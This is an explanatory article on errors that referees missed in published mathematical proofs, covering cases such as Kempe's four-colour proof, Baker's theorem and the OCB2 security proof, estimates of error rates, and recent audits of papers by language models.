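# Errors missed by human referees in long mathematical proofs

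## What is a flawed proof, and who is supposed to catch it before publication?

Mathematicians accept a statement as a theorem once someone has proved it by deriving it step by step from what is already known. Before a journal publishes a proof, its editor normally sends the manuscript to a referee, an expert in the same specialty who reads it and advises whether to accept it. Editors regard serious mistakes in print as rare, but some published proofs contain mistakes that both author and referee missed, and some of these went unnoticed for decades.

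These cases bear on how reliably experts check long arguments, and on whether expert checking can be the standard for reviewing reasoning written by AI. AI models now produce long proofs, and mathematicians have started to referee them.

### What a proof looks like on paper

Students learn a formal definition of proof, which Prospect's *The future of proof* gives as a series of statements, each following from earlier ones and from a fixed list of axioms, or agreed starting points. Short proofs come close to meeting this definition. For example, the notes for EECS 70, a university course, include an early proof that if a whole number a divides both b and c, then a divides b + c. Since a divides b, there is a whole number q with b = aq, and likewise a whole number r with c = ar. Adding the two gives b + c = a(q + r), so a divides b + c.

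Authors build research proofs, which can run to hundreds of pages, from smaller parts. Lancaster University lecture notes call a lemma a "stepping-stone", a result that the author proves on the way to a more important one. Authors also cite theorems from elsewhere without proving them again. Euclid's proof of Pythagoras's theorem, the 47th proposition in the first book of the *Elements*, relies on most of the 46 before it.

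Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, point out that many mathematicians treat published theorems as black boxes. The correctness of a new result then depends on how well referees checked the papers it cites, and the papers behind those. They quote the mathematician Thomas Hales, who said he would feel very fortunate to work through a 1,728-page proof by Almgren in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of its author and editors were reason enough to cite it.

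An informal proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which leaves routine steps to the reader. In the short proof above, for example, the reader has to supply the fact that q + r is a whole number. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), which draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people from publishers, explains that a proof with every detail written down would be too long for anyone to take in. One referee in the study complained that a paper was hard to read because parts of it were too lengthy. But mathematicians disagree about what is routine. Greiffenhagen repeats a joke by the mathematician Boas, who said that if Bohnenblust calls a step obvious, it is obvious, but if von Neumann does, a genius can prove it in three months.

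*A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (2018) notes that a traditional proof may contain ambiguous notation, unstated assumptions and logical gaps that the reader has to sort out. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a proof, but someone must first write the proof in a precise artificial language (Harrison 2008). This rewriting is called formalization, and most published proofs have never gone through it.

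### Misprints, gaps, repairable flaws and false theorems

The product of three consecutive whole numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2), is always a multiple of 6. One proof starts from the fact that among three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. So 2 and 3 both divide the product, and therefore 6 divides it.

An error is a false statement or invalid step that the author believed to be correct. If the author types n(n + 1)(n + 3) in one line and the right expression everywhere else, that is only a misprint, and readers correct it without thinking.

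The proof also has a gap, meaning a step that the proof needs but the author does not justify, whether or not the step is true. The gap is at the word "therefore", where the author does not explain why a number divisible by both 2 and 3 must be a multiple of 6. This step is true because 2 and 3 have no common factor.

Now suppose a careful author tries to close the gap with the lemma that if a and b both divide a number, so does their product ab. The lemma is false, because 4 and 6 both divide 12 but 24 does not. But the proof uses the lemma only for 2 and 3, so the author can add the condition that a and b have no common factor greater than 1, and the theorem about three consecutive numbers still holds. A repairable flaw is an error or gap that somebody can fix so that the theorem still holds.

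Then a second author cites the uncorrected lemma and publishes the theorem that every number divisible by both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24. This is a false theorem, meaning a published result that has a counterexample. The counterexample here is 12, so rewriting the proof cannot fix it.

Gaps give referees more trouble than outright errors do, because every informal proof has gaps and referees must decide which ones matter. The philosopher Don Fallis distinguished steps that an author checked but left out, usually for brevity, from "untraversed" gaps, which the author never checked directly. Some published proofs contain steps that no mathematician has verified. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) cites later interviews with mathematicians by Andersen, who judged such gaps in published proofs to be "quite innocent".

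*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives a stricter rule for separating harmless gaps from serious ones. Its proof-checking policy treats a gap as critical if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader cannot fill it in by standard methods. A proof may omit routine algebra, but not the base case of an induction or a case in a case analysis.

It can be hard to decide whether a gap makes a proof flawed. Proposition 35 of Book III of Euclid's *Elements* says that when two chords of a circle cross, multiplying the lengths of the two pieces of one chord gives the same product as multiplying those of the other. Euclid proves this when both chords pass through the center and when neither does, but he omits the case where only one does. A strict checker would flag the omission, but many geometers would fill in the case and read on. *Does the Proof Prove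 It That Way?* (2026) supplies the missing case, which came to light during work on formalizing the *Elements*, so the proposition still holds. The paper marks 17 gaps of this general sort in Book III alone and acknowledges that what counts as a gap is subjective.

### A wrong proof of a true theorem

A theorem can be true even if its proof is flawed. A pupil who "simplifies" 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

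The same thing happens in research. In 1951 *Mathematische Annalen* published a paper by L. Derwidué on algebraic varieties, the curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. These can have singularities, points where they cross themselves or come to a sharp tip. Derwidué claimed a complete proof that one can always transform a variety into one without singularities, which mathematicians had proved only up to dimension three. Derwidué thanked the algebraist van der Waerden, who had gone through the twelve-page text "literally line by line" in about ten two-hour discussions.

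Oscar Zariski, who had settled the three-dimensional case, then reviewed the paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, a review journal of the American Mathematical Society (AMS). In the review, which Edward Dunne reprints in AMS's *Zariski surgically dissecting a flawed proof* (2015), Zariski criticized both of the main statements on which the argument rested. One was false, which he showed with the simple curve y³ = x⁵. Derwidué's statement gives a certain auxiliary curve multiplicity 1 at a point where the calculation gives 2. Zariski considered the other statement far from proved, and false in its general form. The theorem that Derwidué wanted is nevertheless true, and Hironaka proved it thirteen years later.

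Line-by-line reading can work. Zariski also read closely, but with a different attitude. At each doubtful point he tried to complete the proof, find exactly what was wrong with it, or build a counterexample. He also knew from long work on the problem where the real difficulty lay, and could see that the paper never dealt with it.

### From preprint to print

All the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed held the author primarily responsible for correctness, and the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) does the same. The Mathematical Association of America tells its referees not to act as "boards of certification". Editors still hold referees partly responsible. One said the author is 100 percent responsible and the referee 85 percent, deliberately making the total more than 100. A few editors disapproved of younger mathematicians they had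 met who wanted the journal to find out whether their results were right.

Many papers first appear as preprints, which are public drafts on a server such as arXiv. The server's moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards but do not referee them. Anyone in the field can then spot a flaw, sometimes quickly. For example, the combinatorialists David Jackson and Bruce Richmond posted a proof of the four-color theorem that did not use a computer. The theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Doron Zeilberger argued in *Opinion 185* that they should retract the proof because it was flawed and very unlikely to be fixable. The theorem itself was not in doubt, since earlier mathematicians had proved it with a computer's help.

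Next the author submits the paper to a journal. An editor may reject it without outside review if it does not suit the journal. The most prestigious journals first ask a few senior mathematicians for quick opinions on the importance of the result, and only then look for someone to check whether it is correct. The *Ethical Guidelines of the American Mathematical Society* (2005) allow an editor to accept a paper only when "reasonably certain" that it is correct. Geist and colleagues, like Greiffenhagen, describe a single referee's report as the norm, and one editor defended this by saying that reading a proof takes too much effort to do twice. The International Mathematical Union, however, recommends at least three reports, because referees sometimes make mistakes.

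The referee usually knows the author's name but remains anonymous to the author. Journals give referees few instructions beyond a deadline, and most referees do not check every line. They seldom find a mistake that invalidates the result. Far more often, they tell the author that they cannot follow a step. A sentence or two of explanation resolves many of these queries, but occasionally one uncovers something the author had never considered.

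Refereeing worked well for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nick Katz, one of the referees, kept emailing questions, and Wiles answered them easily until he couldn't answer one, which exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the same flaw earlier, while listening to Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles repaired the argument with Richard Taylor before it was published.

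An author who cannot fill a gap raised by the referee may withdraw the paper. In other cases, the author stays convinced and the referee does not, and they cannot settle the disagreement because the referee has found no definite mistake. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and later learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found anything wrong with it.

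A flaw can still be caught after a paper is accepted but before it is printed. One mathematician told Greiffenhagen of finding a serious mistake that the referee had missed in a paper *Inventiones Mathematicae* was about to publish. The mistake turned up in the galley proofs, the typeset pages that an author checks before printing. The author withdrew the paper, and somebody else proved the result two years later.

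### After publication

In mathematics, "reviewers", as distinct from referees, write short notices of published papers for *Mathematical Reviews* or its European counterpart zbMATH. They may notice an error that the referee missed, as Zariski did, but they are not a reliable safeguard. Mathematical Reviews' *Guide for Reviewers* (1996) defines the main purpose of a review as helping readers decide whether to read the original, and it lets a reviewer recommend printing the author's own summary instead. A reviewer who believes a paper is wrong must describe the error precisely, since the author cannot reply in the same pages. Some items never get a review, according to the editorial statement of Mathematical Reviews.

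Werner also reports, in *Quality control at zbMATH*, that some zbMATH reviewers who find a mistake would rather print the abstract, or leave the paper out of the database, than point it out publicly. The editors try to talk them out of this. In one case, a zbMATH review showed that a published solution of a Millennium Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was incorrect.

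Mathematicians find most mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it in a different way. Authors often find their own. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees watched a doctoral student present a result at the blackboard and saw that it could not be true. The student's computations were right, but they relied on a published paper by someone else that contained the mistake. Errors in important papers are more likely to be found this way because many people use those papers, while a mistake in a paper that nobody reads can stay there indefinitely.

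When somebody finds a flaw in a published paper, the publisher can issue one of several notices. Cafolla (2025), in *Retractions in scientific publishing*, explains that a corrigendum usually corrects an author's mistake and an erratum a publisher's, though the International Mathematical Union uses "erratum" for both. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a corrigendum is only for small errors that leave the conclusions intact, and clear evidence that the findings are unreliable is one of the grounds for retraction, the journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. An expression of concern warns readers when an editor finds a complaint credible but does not yet have enough information to decide. The Committee on Publication Ethics did not set a deadline for any of these steps, and a critic quoted in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction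 guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* objected that retraction notices can take many months to appear.

These categories only partly suit mathematics. A lemma that needs one more condition calls for an erratum, and a false theorem on which the whole paper depends calls for a retraction. Neither fits well when a proof has a gap that nobody can fill but everybody believes the statement. The original stays available whatever notice the journal prints, because Mathematical Reviews expects published articles and all their revisions to persist indefinitely. The author is again expected to act first. The AMS asks mathematicians to correct or withdraw erroneous work promptly, but admits that it cannot enforce its guidelines.

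## Which published proofs turned out to be wrong, and why did nobody notice?

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that one step fails. The mistake is easy to miss even though the argument is short enough to follow in full.

Experts had seen the paper before it appeared. J. J. Sylvester commissioned it, according to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016). William Story read it and simplified parts of it, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*.

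### How Kempe's proof works

Kempe tried to prove by contradiction that four colors are enough for every map. He assumed that some map needs more, and took such a map with as few countries as possible, so four colors are enough for every smaller map. He planned to remove one country, color the rest with four colors, and put the country back without needing a fifth, which would contradict the assumption.

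Kempe needed a country with few neighbors, and he used a counting argument to show that one exists. He only had to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. If such a map has C countries (counting the region outside it as one), P meeting points and B borders, Euler's formula gives C + P = B + 2. Each border has two ends and three borders end at each meeting point, so 3P = 2B, and therefore B = 3C − 6. Each border belongs to two countries, so the average number of borders per country is 2B/C = 6 − 12/C. This is less than six, so at least one country, X, has five neighbors or fewer.

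Remove X and color the rest red, blue, green and yellow. If X's neighbors have three colors or fewer, X can take an unused color. The remaining cases are four neighbors in four different colors and five neighbors that include all four colors.

Kempe invented the color chain for the case of four neighbors. Suppose the neighbors, in order around X, are A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). The red-green chain from A contains every country that can be reached from A by stepping only through red and green countries. Any country that borders this chain from outside is blue or yellow, so red and green can be swapped throughout the chain without giving two neighboring countries the same color.

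If C is not in A's chain, swapping red and green in that chain turns A green, and X can be red. If C is in A's chain, a line of red and green countries runs from A to C and, together with X, forms a closed ring with B on one side and D on the other. A blue-yellow chain starting at B cannot cross the ring to reach D, so swapping blue and yellow in B's chain turns B yellow without changing D, and X can be blue. This part of the proof is correct.

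The five-neighbor case has, in order, A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue). If A's red-yellow chain does not reach C, or its red-green chain does not reach D, a single swap is again enough. Otherwise, a red-yellow ring through A and C separates B from D and E, and a red-green ring through A and D separates E from B and C. Kempe swapped the colors in B's blue-green chain, which turns B green, and in E's blue-yellow chain, which turns E yellow. No neighbor of X is then blue, so X can be colored blue.

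### Heawood's objection

Each of the two swaps is valid by itself, because the red-yellow ring stops B's chain from reaching D and the red-green ring stops E's chain from reaching C. But the rings can cross at a red country, and then a green country in B's chain may border a yellow country in E's chain. In that case, Kempe's two swaps turn both of these neighboring countries blue.

Making the swaps one after the other does not always help. The first swap can turn some green countries in the red-green ring blue, which opens the ring. E's blue-yellow chain can then run through the opening to C, and the second swap turns C blue, so X still has a blue neighbor. Sipka's *Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* quotes Heawood's summary: "Either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail."

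Heawood described his paper as "rather destructive than constructive", but he also proved in it that five colors are enough for every map. The only hard case is a country whose five neighbors have five different colors. One color swap resolves this case, by the same reasoning as for four neighbors. Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society himself and said that he could not correct it.

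Nobody could have corrected Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem by finding a better way to make the two colour swaps. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (Talon, 2020), a thesis that sets out the flawed proof case by case, mentions a planar graph with 17 vertices, found by Alfred Errera in 1921, on which Kempe's method fails. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken still built their 1976 proof on Kempe's chains, and in 1989 they credited him with most of its basic ideas.

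In *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009) tested how often Kempe's method fails, using computer programs that five groups wrote independently. Whether a program succeeds depends on the order in which it takes the countries. On a nine-country map known to defeat the method, four groups' programs failed for about 14 percent of all possible orders and the fifth group's for 3.6 percent. On another nine-country map the failure rate was below 2 percent. The method never fails with eight countries or fewer, and it never failed on the icosahedron, where every country has exactly five neighbors. So a careful reader in 1879 who tried the method on a few small maps would almost certainly have seen it work.

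### False or unproved theorems in modern mathematics

Kempe's theorem was true even though his proof was wrong, but some later published theorems were false. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published one about limits in algebra. One such limit starts with a sequence of abelian groups (groups in which the order of addition does not matter) and a map from each group back to the one before. The limit consists of the sequences of elements, one from each group, in which the maps send each element to the one before it. Properties that hold at every stage can fail in the limit, and an object called lim¹ measures this failure.

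For a sequence of abelian groups, lim¹ is zero if the groups satisfy the Mittag-Leffler condition, which requires that the images of later groups in each group eventually stop shrinking. The whole numbers with doubling as every map fail this condition, because the images are the multiples of 2, of 4, of 8 and so on. Roos extended the result to abelian categories, which are collections of objects that behave in many ways like abelian groups, provided that infinite products in them behave well. In 2002 Neeman showed in *A counterexample to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra* that the extension is false. He noted that many people had known and used it for four decades. Roos repaired it in 2006 by also assuming that the category has a set of generators.

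Noel Baker's 1970 theorem is about transcendental entire functions, which are functions such as e^z that can be defined on the whole complex plane by a power series and are not polynomials. A region is completely invariant under such a function if it consists of exactly the points that the function sends into it. Baker appeared to prove that no such function has two separate completely invariant regions. In his key step, he argued that if two regions without holes do not overlap, then for at least one of them, the set of points that the function sends into it must fall into separate pieces. A completely invariant region is its own set of such points and is in one piece, so two of them would contradict this step.

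Baker's 1970 proof that a transcendental entire function cannot have two disjoint completely invariant domains relies on the claim that two disjoint simply connected domains cannot both have connected preimages under such a function. Julien Duval noticed in 2016 that the argument for this claim is flawed. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018), in *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, showed that the claim is false, even for a function as simple as e^z + z. They built the counterexample by extending one domain with a thin "snake" that winds around the other, then reversing the roles and repeating the process forever.

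They also proved that the step holds whenever the two regions do not touch, or share a boundary point that can be reached from inside both. It therefore holds for any two regions bounded by ordinary curves, which are the only regions anybody would draw on a blackboard.

Baker's theorem became an open question again, though Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith proved it in special cases. Another 2018 paper, *A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components*, follows Baker's ideas and offers new arguments for the case he missed. Any such proof has to use how the function behaves under repeated application, because the counterexample rules out a repair that uses only the shapes of the regions.

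In quantum information theory, Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published the generalized quantum Stein's lemma in 2010. The original lemma gives the rate at which the chance of mistaking one quantum state for another shrinks as the number of copies grows. Their version allows the second state to be any member of a set, such as all states without entanglement (the quantum correlation between separate systems). From this they concluded that one can convert entanglement from one form to another and back without loss, using a broad enough class of operations. A 2015 paper by Brandão and Gilad Gour extended the conclusion to other quantum resources.

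A reader found a mistake in a lemma of a 2021 preprint that adapted the 2010 method to a related problem, and traced it back to Lemma III.9 of the original paper. Berta, Brandão, Plenio, Gour and colleagues, including the people whose results were in doubt, reported the gap in *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (2022).

The seven researchers also checked which published results still held. Half of the main proposition was unaffected. The 2015 claim could still be proved another way for one resource, quantum coherence, and a known result about a measure called squashed entanglement needed only modifications. The general claims about reversibility no longer had a proof. The researchers could neither fill the gap nor refute the lemma. Two proofs of the lemma followed in 2024, one by Ludovico Lami, one of the seven, and one by Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki.

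Some authors have withdrawn a theorem without knowing whether it is true. In *Proof errors*, his online list of flawed proofs, Bernstein cites Semyon Alesker's 2007 retraction of a theorem from a 1999 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Alesker wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann made a similar admission in 2003 about a 1994 theorem in *Inventiones Mathematicae*.

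In 2009, Daniel Biss published a correction pointing out a serious gap in a paper in the *Annals*. That year he and Benson Farb also retracted a theorem published in *Inventiones* and told readers to treat it as an open problem. In 2017, Biss retracted a 2002 paper.

### A broken proof with a practical cost

An error in pure mathematics may waste years of other mathematicians' work, but it seldom affects anyone else. Errors in cryptography can affect more people, because engineers choose encryption schemes partly based on security proofs. Such a proof usually shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also break a simpler component inside it. If the proof is right, users only have to trust that the component is secure.

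In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, an authenticated encryption scheme, which is meant to keep messages secret and expose any tampering. OCB2 became an ISO standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the scheme, which showed that the security theorem was false. The error had gone unnoticed for 14 years, even though experts in the field look for attacks professionally.

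In 2007, David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published a security proof for XCB, a scheme used in disk encryption. In the autumn of 2024, two teams independently reported an error in the proof, four days apart.

| Proof | Published | Flaw reported | Years between | Found or reported by | Kind of flaw | Fate of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four-color theorem | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | Heawood | Two valid swaps that can clash | True; proved in 1976 |
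| Tait, four-color theorem | 1880 | 1891 | 11 | Petersen | Error in the proof | True; proved in 1976 |
| Roos, limits in abelian categories | 1961 | 2002 | 41 | Neeman | False theorem | True with an added assumption |
| Baker, completely invariant regions | 1970 | 2016 | 46 | Duval | False intermediate step | Open in 2018 |
| Alesker, *Annals* theorem | 1999 | 2007 | 8 | Alesker | Error in the proof | Unknown in 2007 |
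| Biss, 2002 paper | 2002 | 2017 | 15 | Biss | Error in the proof | Withdrawn with the paper |
| Rogaway, security of OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | Inoue and Minematsu | Error in the proof | False; practical attacks exist |
| Brandão and Plenio, quantum Stein's lemma | 2010 | 2022 | 12 | Berta and colleagues | Gap at a lemma | Proved in 2024 |

### Why the errors lasted

Most of the results were believable, and several were true. Readers who doubt a theorem look for a counterexample, and true theorems such as the four-color theorem have none. Even the false theorems held in the obvious cases. Roos's statement holds for ordinary abelian groups, and Baker's step holds for every region with a simple boundary.

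In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a false theorem in number theory whose counterexamples were hard to spot. The theorem implied that a number is an nth power if it passes a certain test at all but finitely many primes. A number passes the test at a prime p if, roughly, it leaves the same remainder as some nth power on division by p, p², p³ and so on. George Whaples later published a second proof of the theorem.

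In 1948 Shianghao Wang found a counterexample to the theorem with n = 8. The number 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime, but it is not the eighth power of any rational number. For any odd prime p, at least one of 2, −2 and −1 is a square modulo p. If x² ≡ ±2 (mod p), then x⁸ ≡ 16, and if i² ≡ −1 (mod p), then (1 + i)⁸ ≡ 16. Two mathematicians had published proofs of the theorem in separate papers, and both had missed this exception, which takes three lines to check. Wang published a corrected theorem in 1950.

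Mathematicians also cite theorems without rereading the proofs. In *Some instructive mathematical errors*, Brent (2021) reports that his own paper on the binary Euclidean algorithm, a method for finding greatest common divisors, had significant errors that nobody noticed for 21 years, although other papers had referred to it several times.

An error can also survive when someone works through the proof again. In 2021 Léo Agélas sent Brent a preprint that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the zeros of a family of functions. It relied on an identity that Vassilev-Missana had published in a refereed journal in 2016. The identity was (1 − P(s))² = 2/ζ(s) − 1 + P(2s), where P(s) is the sum of 1/pˢ over all primes p, and ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. Agélas had written out a proof of a more general version, but he borrowed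 the original arguments and repeated their error.

Brent solved the identity for 2/ζ(s) and set s = 2. One side came to 1.2159 and the other to 1.2230. He could also refute it without a computer by writing both sides as sums of terms in 1/nˢ. The term for n = 30 appears on only one side, because 30 has three different prime factors and the other side produces only numbers with at most two. He recommends checking identities numerically whenever it is convenient, which is good advice for formulas but would not have helped with Baker's regions.

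Several of Baker's successors had the same problem as Agélas. They used Baker's argument to sharpen or generalize his theorem, and so repeated the flaw in their own proofs. In the Brandão–Plenio case, however, reusing the method in a new setting led a reader to the mistake. Catching such errors seems to depend on whether somebody reads the borrowed argument with suspicion, and people rarely have a reason to.

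The bad step often looks like one that the reader has just checked. In Kempe's proof, the reader has already seen that a ring blocks a chain and that a swap is harmless. The last case applies each fact correctly, and the only error is in using them together. Talon presents the argument as a finished proof before revealing the flaw, and remarks that the reader may have overlooked it. Kempe's presentation made the error harder to notice. Sipka points out that his paper is almost all prose and that its 16 diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions. None shows a complicated map on which a reader could have followed the swaps.

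Referees can also miss errors because they trust the author. In 1888 Henri Poincaré entered an essay on the motion of three bodies under gravity in a competition sponsored by the king of Sweden and Norway, and won. The judges, Hermite, Weierstrass and Mittag-Leffler, were among Europe's leading mathematicians, but they missed a serious error. Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor preparing the essay for print, found passages he could not follow. He wrote that he would not have hesitated to call one of them a great mistake "if the author were not what he is".

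Phragmén kept questioning Poincaré's proof of the stability of the solar system, and in December 1889 Poincaré admitted that it was invalid. Mittag-Leffler had to recall almost every printed copy. The corrected version was about twice as long, and while writing it Poincaré discovered what is now called chaos.

The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky combined several of these reasons in 2014, when he argued that a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check, comes from a trusted author and resembles correct ones. Reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because experts also believed Kempe, a barrister who did mathematics in his spare time.

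Finally, corrections often don't reach other mathematicians. In 1896 Charles de la Vallée Poussin rediscovered Kempe's error, apparently unaware that Heawood had published it six years earlier. Brent and a coauthor published a conjecture that Paul Erdős had already disproved in a hard-to-find 1960 paper in Russian. Erdős's disproof was itself faulty, and he and Sárközy corrected it only about 20 years later. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith heard of Duval's discovery from a colleague, Alex Eremenko. They then published a description of the error and a summary of the affected papers, which most readers of a flawed paper don't get.

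Journals do not always make it easy to correct published papers. Theodore Hill found counterexamples to a 2006 paper, and Bernstein cites the history of that case to show how badly the correction process works. Bernstein also lists a 2025 account in which Daniel Litt describes how an attempt to prove a conjecture kept running into recent papers that were wrong.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

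These cases are not representative of mathematics as a whole. They are well known because the theorems were important, many people relied on them, and somebody eventually found the flaw. Errors in papers that nobody reads are missing from the record. Small, repairable flaws also tend to go unrecorded, because adding a missing condition in a later paper attracts little attention. The known cases are therefore more serious than a typical error.

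The lists also leave out most errors caught before publication, because a referee who finds one normally tells only the editor and the author. One that did become known was in Hans Rademacher's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* had accepted the paper and scheduled it for May 1945, but Carl Siegel found a flaw and Rademacher withdrew it at the last moment.

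The table also doesn't show that errors are now found faster. An error in a 2010 paper that was found by 2026 lasted at most 16 years, while one in a 1961 paper could have lasted 65. The table omits recent papers whose errors will take 40 years to find. Bernstein considers older lists misleading because their mostly old examples suggest that the problem has gone away. His own list has several entries from the 2020s, but he chose them because they were wrong, and a count of errors can't show how common they are unless we know how many papers were checked.

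## How often do published proofs contain errors?

Estimating how common errors are requires reading a set of papers and counting both the sound and the flawed ones, which hardly anyone has done for mathematics. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) found errors in a third of one small set of papers, and he knew of no other data on the question.

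### Lamport's count of Bergman's reviews

George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, had reviewed all the papers in the set for *Mathematical Reviews*. According to Lamport, he was one of the few reviewers there who read papers carefully, and he found errors in many of them.

Bergman had written 51 reviews when he first showed them to Lamport, who judged that 17 of the papers, a third, contained an error. Lamport counted a false statement only if its author had believed it, which rules out misprints, and he ignored mistakes that were easy to correct. He also didn't count gaps, where a step is true but the author failed to justify it.

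About 25 years later he found all of Bergman's reviews online, 84 by then, and classified them again. Of the 84 papers, 28 had an error, again a third. In 11 of those, or 13 percent of all 84, a result was itself incorrect.

The 84 papers are not a random sample of the mathematical literature, because they all come from Bergman's own area, ring theory, which studies systems where one can add, subtract and multiply but not always divide. Lamport knows of no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but he has no data on them. If the sample were random, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 24 to 44 percent for the share of papers with an error, and from about 7 to 22 percent for the share with incorrect results.

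The papers also depend on one another. In the first batch, two of the eight papers with incorrect results went wrong because they relied on two other papers' results that Bergman had found to be incorrect. Two of the papers that Lamport counted as free of error only corrected errors that Bergman had reported earlier. So the 84 papers give less information than 84 unrelated ones would, and the true interval is wider.

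Lamport admits that the classification is subjective, because it depends on what each paper's author believed. He takes some comfort from having reached the same total of 17 twice, a quarter of a century apart, but the second time he couldn't decide about one review and counted that paper as error-free so that the total would match. He reports no classification by anyone else and invites others to try. Bergman may also have missed errors, which would make the share too low.

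Lamport also misquoted his own figure for years. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologized for having said in talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect *theorems*, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. The share with an incorrect theorem is 13 percent. He restated the claim with the right wording in *Making Math More Rigorous* (Lamport, 2022), which appeared in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in January 2024. But there he refers to evidence about "all published, refereed math papers", which is a broad claim to base on one ring theorist's reviews.

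### Guesses by mathematicians

An older and higher figure comes from Philip Davis, who wrote in 1972 that a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Greiffenhagen quotes the remark with that qualification, but *Mathematical Proofs in Practice* (Frans and Kosolosky, 2014) omits it and reports that Davis says half of published proofs contain errors.

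An editor, probably Ralph Boas, reportedly said that proofs are wrong "half the time". *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) attributes the remark to Boas. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives a fuller version, in which Boas said that most new results in the papers reviewed were true but that perhaps half the proofs were plainly wrong. Gwern also quotes a mathematician who put the share of seriously flawed papers at around 1 percent or lower. These are impressions from people who had read a lot of mathematics, not counts of errors.

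In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. His list doesn't give an error rate because he didn't check a fixed set of papers.

### Errors that journals correct

Published corrections are much easier to count than errors, because databases label them. Joseph Grcar counted them in 2013 and found that mathematics journals publish corrections at a significantly lower rate than journals in other fields. Frans and Kosolosky, who report this, doubt that mathematicians make fewer errors. One possible reason for the low rate is that mathematicians expect refereed papers to be free of error. Grcar pointed to another, that mathematics journals seldom have a policy that invites corrections. Some journals privately advise authors to post corrections on their own websites.

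Two studies of other fields give a sense of scale. *Errata in Medical Publications* (Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues, 2014) found 4.2 errata reports per 100 articles in 20 medical journals, and about a quarter of the reports involved a major error. *Correction notices in psychology* (Heyman and Maerten, 2020) examined the three psychology journals with the most corrections from 2010 to 2018. Two had published about one correction per 100 articles, and the third about three.

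Most of those psychology corrections would not count as errors in Lamport's sense. The largest group concerned details such as author order, affiliations or funding. Of 214 corrections, 65 changed results, and only three of those included a statement that the main conclusion had changed. A field can therefore have a high correction rate because its journals carefully correct minor details.

Many errors in published mathematics become known without a journal ever reporting them. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls an earlier blog post in which he admitted four substantive mathematical errors in his published papers. His students and colleagues had pointed them out, and none affected a paper's main message. He found one "post of shame" easier than several errata, and thought it would reach more people. Frans and Kosolosky describe another case,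 in which two critics posted counterexamples to a published paper online. The journal had neither published their comment nor retracted the paper.

People use "error rate" for three different numbers. The largest is the share of papers that contain an error, which nobody knows. The second is the share in which somebody has noticed an error, which depends on how many people read each paper and how carefully. The smallest is the share that a journal has publicly corrected. Lamport's figure of one third is an example of the second, but only for papers that had at least one careful reader. Grcar's rates are examples of the smallest, so they are compatible with Lamport's figure even if errors were equally common in every field.

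### Audits by language models

Since 2025, mathematicians have been able to use language models to read papers in bulk, which should bring the number of noticed errors closer to the number that exist. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. If "a few dozen" means between 30 and 50, he found mistakes in 10 to 17 percent of the papers.

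One of the five was his own, a 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum*. He asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check it because he had long wondered about a subtle calculation in its last section. According to the model's output, the proof of Theorem 17 describes certain objects incorrectly, but the theorem still seems to hold with the right description. His coauthor had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other mistakes were worse, and the model produced valid counterexamples to stated theorems.

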